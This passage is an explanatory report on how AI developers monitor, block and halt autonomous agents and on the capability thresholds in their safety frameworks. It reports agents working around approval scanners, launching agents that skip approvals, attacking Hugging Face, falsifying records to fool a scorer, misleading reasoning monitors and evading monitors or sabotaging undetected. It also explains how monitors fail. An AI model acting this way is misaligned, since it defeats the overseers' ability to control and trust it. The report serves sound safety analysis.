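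OpenAI also found that a long-running model can learn where an approval system has gaps and work around it. When a scanner blocked its internal model from using a login credential, the model treated the block as another obstacle. In a later test of the new safeguards, the same model started a second coding agent in a mode that skips the usual approvals, although the job did not require it. OpenAI rated this low in severity, but it removed the layer meant to ensure that a person was consulted.

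### Classifiers that block an action

An automatic classifier can check every action without tiring or delaying the agent much. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one for its evaluations. It looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

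Ending the task stops a persistent model from working around a block. If the classifier only refused the call, the agent could try again in another way, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner. However, a false alarm destroys the whole run, which is tolerable in a test but much less so for a customer whose agent has worked all night.

Besides the cyber classifiers, Anthropic's released products include classifiers that block dangerous actions its coding agent, Claude Code, would otherwise take without asking in auto mode. Neither kind was active in the four break-ins.

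A classifier must usually produce a result quickly, before the action takes effect, which limits how much of the run it can use. An attempt to delete a production database is easier to detect than an agent's reason for opening an email account.

### Judging the whole trajectory

After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews each run while it is in progress. OpenAI wants its safeguards to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether the next action is allowed. The monitor checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and prompt the user to look more closely. The user can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what an agent has done and when the monitor has intervened.

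With a monitor, the user answers one question about a suspicious pattern instead of many about single actions. The monitor can also connect steps that a person would have seen hours apart. In the Mythos 5 run, it could have compared the new email account with the assignment, which did not call for one. The monitor needs the assignment's limits to make such a comparison, so Anthropic requires outside testers to give their monitor the scope of the exercise. They must also have it watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously.

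An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst of the three, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated and nobody was getting hurt. METR had similar trouble with the agents it used to read OpenAI's transcripts.

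Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would prevent this but would lose valuable evidence, such as the private notes that would have exposed METR's mock attack inside Anthropic. It may be better for one monitor to judge only the actions and another to read the reasoning as well. Any disagreement between them would be a reason to investigate.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. If a developer penalizes the model whenever that reasoning reveals a bad plan, the model may learn to stop writing the plan down while still following it. Developers try to avoid this, but Anthropic found that faulty settings had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the written reasoning. When Anthropic added its blocking classifier to training, it modified the classifier so that the model would not earn rewards for evading it.

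### OpenAI's staged monitoring

Reading every run closely would be expensive, and even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If a fraction *r* of runs go out of scope, and the monitor flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of all other runs, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{dr}{dr + f(1-r)}$$

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 runs goes out of scope, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the other runs. In a million runs, it raises 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A user who sees more than a hundred false alarms for each real one will probably learn to press "continue" whenever an alarm appears.

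A second, more careful check can fix most of this. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones remain. Nearly half of the alarms that reach a person are then real, but nine more of the 100 bad runs are missed. The second check examines only about 1% of the runs. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a developer would monitor in stages.

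OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated stages before any person is involved: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. The probes are small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They don't depend on what the model writes about its plans, so they could help in cases like that of Mythos 5. The later stages use more computing power and examine tool calls, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

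OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, OpenAI let ExploitGym continue once responders had traced the alert to it. Under the new rule, tracing the alert would not be enough, since the agents really were probing the internal network. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the run as stopping if staff can't clear the alarm in time, but OpenAI's wording is that staff are expected to stop it. The rule therefore still depends on people following it under pressure to keep expensive work going.

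Monitoring can catch problems only in the runs it covers. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. Anthropic similarly monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation of its most capable models.

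### The power to halt

People need a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent. The stop orders Yue repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work models do on the company's research infrastructure. The system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This stops the agent even if it doesn't notice or obey an order, because it can't take another step without model output.

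OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. It is designed to stop the models' output if it goes down itself, so a fault interrupts research instead of leaving agents running with no way to stop them.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. If OpenAI takes the full 30 minutes to send an alert and staff take another 30 to assess it, more than an hour passes before the agent stops. A halt after an hour would probably have made a large difference at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one server. It would have come too late for the malicious package from Mythos 5, which was online for only about an hour, and for PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

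Quick, irreversible harm therefore has to be prevented by limited permissions, a sandbox, approval or a classifier. Halting the agent is more useful against a long campaign with many steps, where approving single actions works worst. Halting does not undo what the agent has already done. A package it published stays on the public registry, and stolen data stays wherever the agent put it.

### How well do the safeguards work?

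The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested their safeguards on the incidents of the summer.

| Safeguard | What the developer tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's production harness and system prompt | Tests of models' tendency to compromise infrastructure | The tendency can fall more than 100-fold |
| OpenAI's automatic review of actions | Runs from the Hugging Face attack | Would have flagged many dangerous actions |
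| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Anthropic's three main incidents | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifiers | The same three | Would have blocked two |
| Anthropic's new live blocking monitors | The incidents | Catch the behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic's new offline monitors | The three main incidents | Would have missed the Mythos 5 case |

The largest effect, a 100-fold reduction, came from the ordinary product set-up, which combines the harness software with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model at the start. OpenAI tested the two together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also says the tendency "can drop" by this much, which may describe a favourable case. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and one agent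 was enough to find and share the first set of credentials.

Anthropic's results support checking agents' actions while they work. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but they block hacking in general, so they are of little use in a test of hacking skill. The auto-mode result, two out of three, is closer to what a customer could expect from an agent doing ordinary work, but three incidents is a very small sample.

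The developers ran all of these tests on past incidents. They knew what had gone wrong when they chose the tests, and had built several of the safeguards in response. Known incidents are also easier to catch than new ones. A retrospective test can show that a safeguard would have helped if it had been on, which is useful because many of the failures came from safeguards that were off. But to estimate fairly how much a safeguard will catch in future, developers need to test it on incidents its designers have never seen, and against agents or people who actively try to evade it. OpenAI now tests its monitors on simulated attacks and has red-teamers attack them, in addition to replaying recorded incidents.

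OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, but the model did not always attempt the same thing again. OpenAI found that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. It had retrained the model as well as adding a monitor, so this result reflects the combined effect of both changes.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the right combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would in that case together miss one in a hundred, but they would miss one in ten if the same attacks fooled both. The false belief that allowed Mythos 5 to continue also misled the monitor that read its reasoning, so those two layers failed together. A sandbox or a missing permission would not have failed for that reason, because neither depends on what a model believes.

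### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself, though this varies widely between kinds of work. According to The Next Web, the company told The Register that the figure comes from internal research and that it will not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing power it monitors, so the total amount used for monitoring is unknown.

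OpenAI and Anthropic also lost development time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In the spring, before the incidents, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Competitors can avoid these delays by skipping such precautions, at least until they have an incident of their own.

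The main drawback for users is interruption. OpenAI says it made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less without weakening the safeguards. It does not report how often the monitor pauses a session or how often users then tell the agent to continue. Those two numbers would help show whether users are still making a decision at each pause. If users nearly always continue, the alarms may be mostly false, or users may have stopped reading them. Developers could tell which by having someone else review a sample of the pauses that users dismissed.

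Too many interruptions can also make people less safe, because they may switch to a mode with fewer checks to avoid them. Anthropic is building controls to keep its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, but a customer who wants an agent to work through the night may choose weaker protections on purpose.

Agents that train and take tests only in sealed environments encounter mostly simulated websites and companies, which may be part of why Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. Cutting off internet access prevents harm during development, but it also gives developers fewer chances to see how a model behaves on real systems.

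## Which capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards?

Safeguards cost money and slow development, so developers need a way to decide when a model requires stronger ones. Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework for this purpose. In it, the company names dangerous capabilities and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.

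The firmest thresholds concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Rules about agents that escape human control are newer and looser, and OpenAI has no threshold for how long an agent can work alone. In 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had crossed its cybersecurity threshold, so the company paused part of its work on the model, added safeguards, and released Astra 27 days later.

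### From a threat to a rule

A framework starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. In one account, a criminal uses an agent to attack far more organisations than a human team could. The developer works out what the agent would need to do, in this case carry out a whole cyberattack without help. It then chooses tests of that ability, such as practice networks that experts find hard to break into. The threshold is the level of ability at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough, and the framework sets out what the developer must do when a model reaches it.

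*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of these documents, finds that they share several other features, including tests designed not to underestimate a model's capabilities, a timetable for testing, and oversight from inside and outside the company. Many of the policies also commit the developer to halting development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it are in place.

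Tests rarely show exactly when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says some tests can establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability but not that it has one. A model that fails an easy version of a task probably can't do the hard version, but a model that passes might still fail against a real target with defenders watching.

Some test results leave the developer unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI has treated some models with such results as having crossed it. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since the same model may later perform better with a better harness.

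Most thresholds measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model that can break into well-defended systems crosses the cybersecurity threshold even if it has never tried to do so without permission. Constantly overstepping its permissions does not put a model over the threshold if it lacks that skill.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

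OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently qualify:

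| Capability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
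| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |

A High model makes an existing kind of danger significantly worse. OpenAI must secure it during development and have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when it wrote this version, and for all three capabilities it must halt further development until it has.

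For cybersecurity, the High level also requires OpenAI to protect against the model's own misaligned actions before using the model internally on a large scale. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, acknowledges that the lower two did little in practice, since every new model would be at least Medium. But it describes their removal as a loss, because a full scale made it easier to think about how dangerous different models were.

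### Long-range autonomy

OpenAI's 2023 framework treated a model's autonomy as a single category. In 2025 OpenAI divided it into three. It kept thresholds for self-improvement, but made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, in which a model survives and spreads on its own, "research categories". These have no thresholds because OpenAI judged that its threat models for them were not yet mature enough.

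OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause harm at the High level, such as a cyberattack. The response it lists is that OpenAI should write a report on its safeguards against misalignment, but this applies only if the model is also High or Critical in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, the three main categories. An agent that could work alone for a month would not trigger this response if it had no dangerous skill in those areas.

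OpenAI's strongest models now have such a skill. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

Two other research categories cover behaviour that could defeat the framework. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must test in a way that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that act as monitors. If OpenAI finds this, its argument that its safeguards are sufficient must hold despite that behaviour.

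Fifteen months before the attack at Hugging Face, the framework also anticipated part of what happened. It warns that a model with both High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past its sandbox or monitoring, and so "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks."

### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with rules in the EU and California. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions about the most severe risks. The newer framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

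It also covers loss of control, which OpenAI defines as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's or user's controls, and a model that does something by itself that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI describes three tiers, each of which combines skill with the ability to deceive:

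| Tier | Skill | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with many steps reliably, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Is broadly equivalent to an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection in various kinds of tests, and can evade monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods | Is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping human control |

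OpenAI's example of a Tier 3 model is one that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people are trying to stop it. This closely resembles the later stages of the takeover route Cotra describes.

The tiers are less binding than the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI doesn't list separate safeguards for each tier. It judges how much risk remains after its safeguards, and if that risk is too high, it reduces the risk before releasing the model. OpenAI also calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. The framework applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is a model that gets around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and most ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

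### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the current version, which dates from February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular public Risk Reports. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

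Two of the policy's thresholds bear on autonomous agents. The threshold for high-stakes misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people by themselves. This threshold depends on how a company uses a model as well as on the model's abilities, so the same model could be below it in a chat window and above it when it helps to run the company's research. For systems that reach the threshold, Anthropic assesses in its Risk Reports how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe and what limits that risk. METR's reviewers examined one of these assessments in October.

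The threshold for AI research concerns models that greatly accelerate the development of better models. A company meets it if this acceleration has already happened or if the company expects it to happen. METR's November review concerned an early warning threshold, but on 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for acceleration itself. The announcement was in Anthropic's amended S-1, a document that companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

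If a threshold can count as met once a company expects the acceleration, the company has time to prepare before it arrives. But under the February policy, meeting a threshold mainly requires Anthropic to explain the risk publicly and show what it is doing about it. It does not by itself require Anthropic to stop developing models.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Most concern misuse, but the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, also has two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern a model that might work against its developers. Google DeepMind describes its approach to these two levels as exploratory.

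Both levels depend on two abilities. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The suggested response is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought.

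A model reaches Level 2 when Google DeepMind can't rule this out even with such a monitor in place. The framework has no settled response for that level and leaves the question to further research. In effect, the levels measure how much oversight a model could defeat. OpenAI's Tier 2 also depends on whether the model can evade monitoring of its reasoning, but OpenAI must see the model reliably doing so. Google DeepMind, by contrast, must rule out the danger to keep a model below its levels.

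The same version extended Google DeepMind's rules for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The rules now cover large-scale internal use as well as release. Before using such a model widely, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for loss of control and three other risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

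Signatories must define tiers of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. If a model's risk is not acceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it. They must also consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. The Code does not set the tiers, so companies can set different thresholds and still comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in OpenAI's document come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight.

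Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack shows how hard this definition is to apply. OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in a test meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that shows a greater catastrophic risk.

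The Code and the Californian law require companies to have capability thresholds, publish them and act consistently with them, but neither sets a level at which development must stop.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Until August 2026, OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level. The release before Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the High level in cybersecurity. On 7 August the company announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the first steps:

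- stricter isolation, network limits and protection of the model's weights
- a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements
- monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests
- testing by government agencies and selected safety organisations
- recommended security controls for outside testers

These steps were narrower than a plain reading of the framework might suggest. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, yet some work on Astra continued. One possible justification is that OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. Another is that the halt lasts only until the safeguards are *specified*, so work that met a newly written standard could arguably continue. The second justification makes the rule much weaker,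 because a company can write a standard quickly.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with those for safety and alignment research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

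The threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post presented the attack and the Astra results together as the reasons for urgency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that attacked Hugging Face was not monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI might well have paused some training even if Astra had been weaker.

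OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, though it still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The result was hard to interpret because information about those flaws might have been in Astra's training data. To resolve this uncertainty, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

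Those tests start from known flaws, but a model must find flaws itself to reach the Critical threshold. Experts therefore had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both well defended. It found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based its conclusion on both the tests and the expert work, and it did not publish a threshold score. The framework refers to "many" critical systems, and deciding how many that means is a matter of judgment.

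The company then had to guard against two dangers, criminals using Astra and Astra acting without permission. It reports several results on these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to compromise the surrounding systems when given the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in a simulation | 56% | 0% |
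| Misaligned behaviour of higher severity in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | (baseline) | About half as many flags |

Astra's refusals still fail about one time in 12 on this test, so OpenAI also relies on account monitoring and on classifiers that check requests. The zero in the second row is encouraging because the test recreates the conditions of the July attack, but the post does not give the number of runs. With 100 runs, zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

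### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. The framework allows the release of a Critical model only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards did.

At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate requests from everyone else.

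OpenAI also applied its misalignment monitor to all customer work in which Astra uses tools. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review a paused action, but a task sent to Astra through OpenAI's API simply stops. OpenAI warned that false alarms could affect work unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. A model of this kind must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff can use it.

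The monitoring may be less reliable for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It also stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade detection.

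Evading a monitor when instructed to is close to the second half of Tier 2 on OpenAI's loss-of-control scale, but that tier requires a model to evade detection reliably, not just "sometimes". The safety overview does not place Astra in any of the three tiers, so the release terms followed from the cybersecurity threshold, even though several of the safeguards were meant to stop Astra from acting without permission.

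### Later pauses

The next pause came less than three weeks after the release, and no capability threshold triggered it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the internet. OpenAI stopped the run. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and run its own attacks on the system to look for further gaps.

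IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for the pause. Its safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network controls, so the safety case no longer justified continuing. The pause ended on 1 October.

A safety case can therefore trigger a stop when a capability threshold would not. Astra's rating was the same on 21 September as on 19 September, but OpenAI had learned that one of its assumptions was false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. It doubts they can soon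 be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI went further by ending all live internet access during frontier training.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic at first maintained, in August, that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. It had, however, paused some of its riskier training environments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment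 and that no incident had prompted it. The February policy contains no unilateral commitment to pause, so the delay was voluntary.

### The promised revision

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover safeguards across training and release, and to better reflect the environments models work in.

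As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for its safety documentation. Its list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November includes updated rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release, which are much of what the revision was meant to cover. It does not replace the 2025 thresholds, so there is still no threshold for long-range autonomy.

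### The triggers nearest to autonomous action

| Developer and framework | Trigger nearest to autonomous action | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Critical cybersecurity: the model attacks well-defended systems without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then apply them during development and release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Long-range autonomy: no threshold | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in another category |
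| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Loss of control, Tier 2: expert-level work and reliable evasion of monitoring | No fixed safeguards; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | High-stakes misalignment: heavy reliance, extensive access and some ability to deceive | A public assessment of the risk and of what limits it; no unilateral commitment to pause |
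| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Great acceleration of AI research, observed or expected | Public explanation of the risk and the safeguards; no unilateral commitment to pause |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Instrumental reasoning, Level 1: the model might undermine human control if nobody adds safeguards | Automated monitoring of the chain of thought |
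| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Instrumental reasoning, Level 2: the model might do so despite that monitoring | Not yet settled |

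## How are the thresholds justified, and do they fit this risk?

Developers justify a capability threshold by describing how a model could cause severe harm, then estimating how skilled it would have to be. Few thresholds are numbers, and most leave the final decision to the company's judgement. Capability thresholds suit misuse fairly well, because a criminal already wants to cause harm and lacks only the skill. They fit the incidents of 2026 less well, because those agents had plenty of skill and the harm depended on what they tended to do, what they could access and whether anyone was monitoring them.

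### OpenAI's five criteria

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.

Fixing the comparison at 2021 stops the standard from drifting. If OpenAI compared each model with the best tools already on the market, each might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none might ever count as new.

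A capability has to meet all five criteria, so severity alone is not enough. For example, OpenAI has no nuclear threshold. It argues that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study nuclear weapons development, and that anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material.

OpenAI says it may leave a capability without thresholds either because nobody can yet measure it rigorously or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Both reasons seem to apply to long-range autonomy. The ability to work alone for a week harms nobody by itself, but it gives an agent many more chances to find a flaw in its sandbox. Judging each capability separately by the harm it can cause understates the risk from one whose main effect is to defeat safeguards.

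The severity criterion also excludes everything that agents did in 2026. OpenAI argues that a high bar directs attention to the worst risks, while its other safety work covers lesser harms. This division is sensible, but small incidents are also the best warning of large ones, so a framework built around severe harm needs some way to respond to the small ones.

### Where there are numbers

For each capability that qualifies, OpenAI writes a threat model with advice from outside experts, and its Safety Advisory Group approves it. The thresholds come from these threat models, and they vary in how much they leave open:

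| Part of OpenAI's framework | Number or comparison | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | A person with basic training, using the tools of 2021 | How much extra help is "meaningful", and for how many such people |
| Cybersecurity, High | None | Which targets are "reasonably" well defended |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | None | How many critical systems are "many" |
| AI self-improvement, High | A strong mid-career engineer for every researcher, compared with 2024 | How to measure the effect |
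| AI self-improvement, Critical | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, such as four weeks | What counts as a generation, and how long "several months" is |
| Safeguards | None | When they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Comparisons with people are easier for outsiders to understand than benchmark scores and more directly related to the harm in question, but they still need a cut-off. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with older tools and 15% succeed with a model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, but most novices still fail, and the framework does not specify whether that counts as meaningful help.

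OpenAI also chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. These are scores suggesting that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and the framework does not list them. The Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to draw out the capability. The decision then rests on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

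*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post criticising the April 2025 version, objects that the biology threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. The High level for cybersecurity requires a model to *automate* attacks, so a model that made human hackers far more effective might stay below it. The post's sharpest criticism is that requiring safeguards to "sufficiently" minimize a risk doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be, because that is the right goal at any level of capability.

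The case for judgement is that a fixed score can mislead. Astra's perfect result on a public hacking benchmark was inconclusive by itself, and OpenAI reached a cautious conclusion by judging the wider evidence. But outsiders can't check a judgement as they could a score, and a company may judge less cautiously when more money is at stake.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

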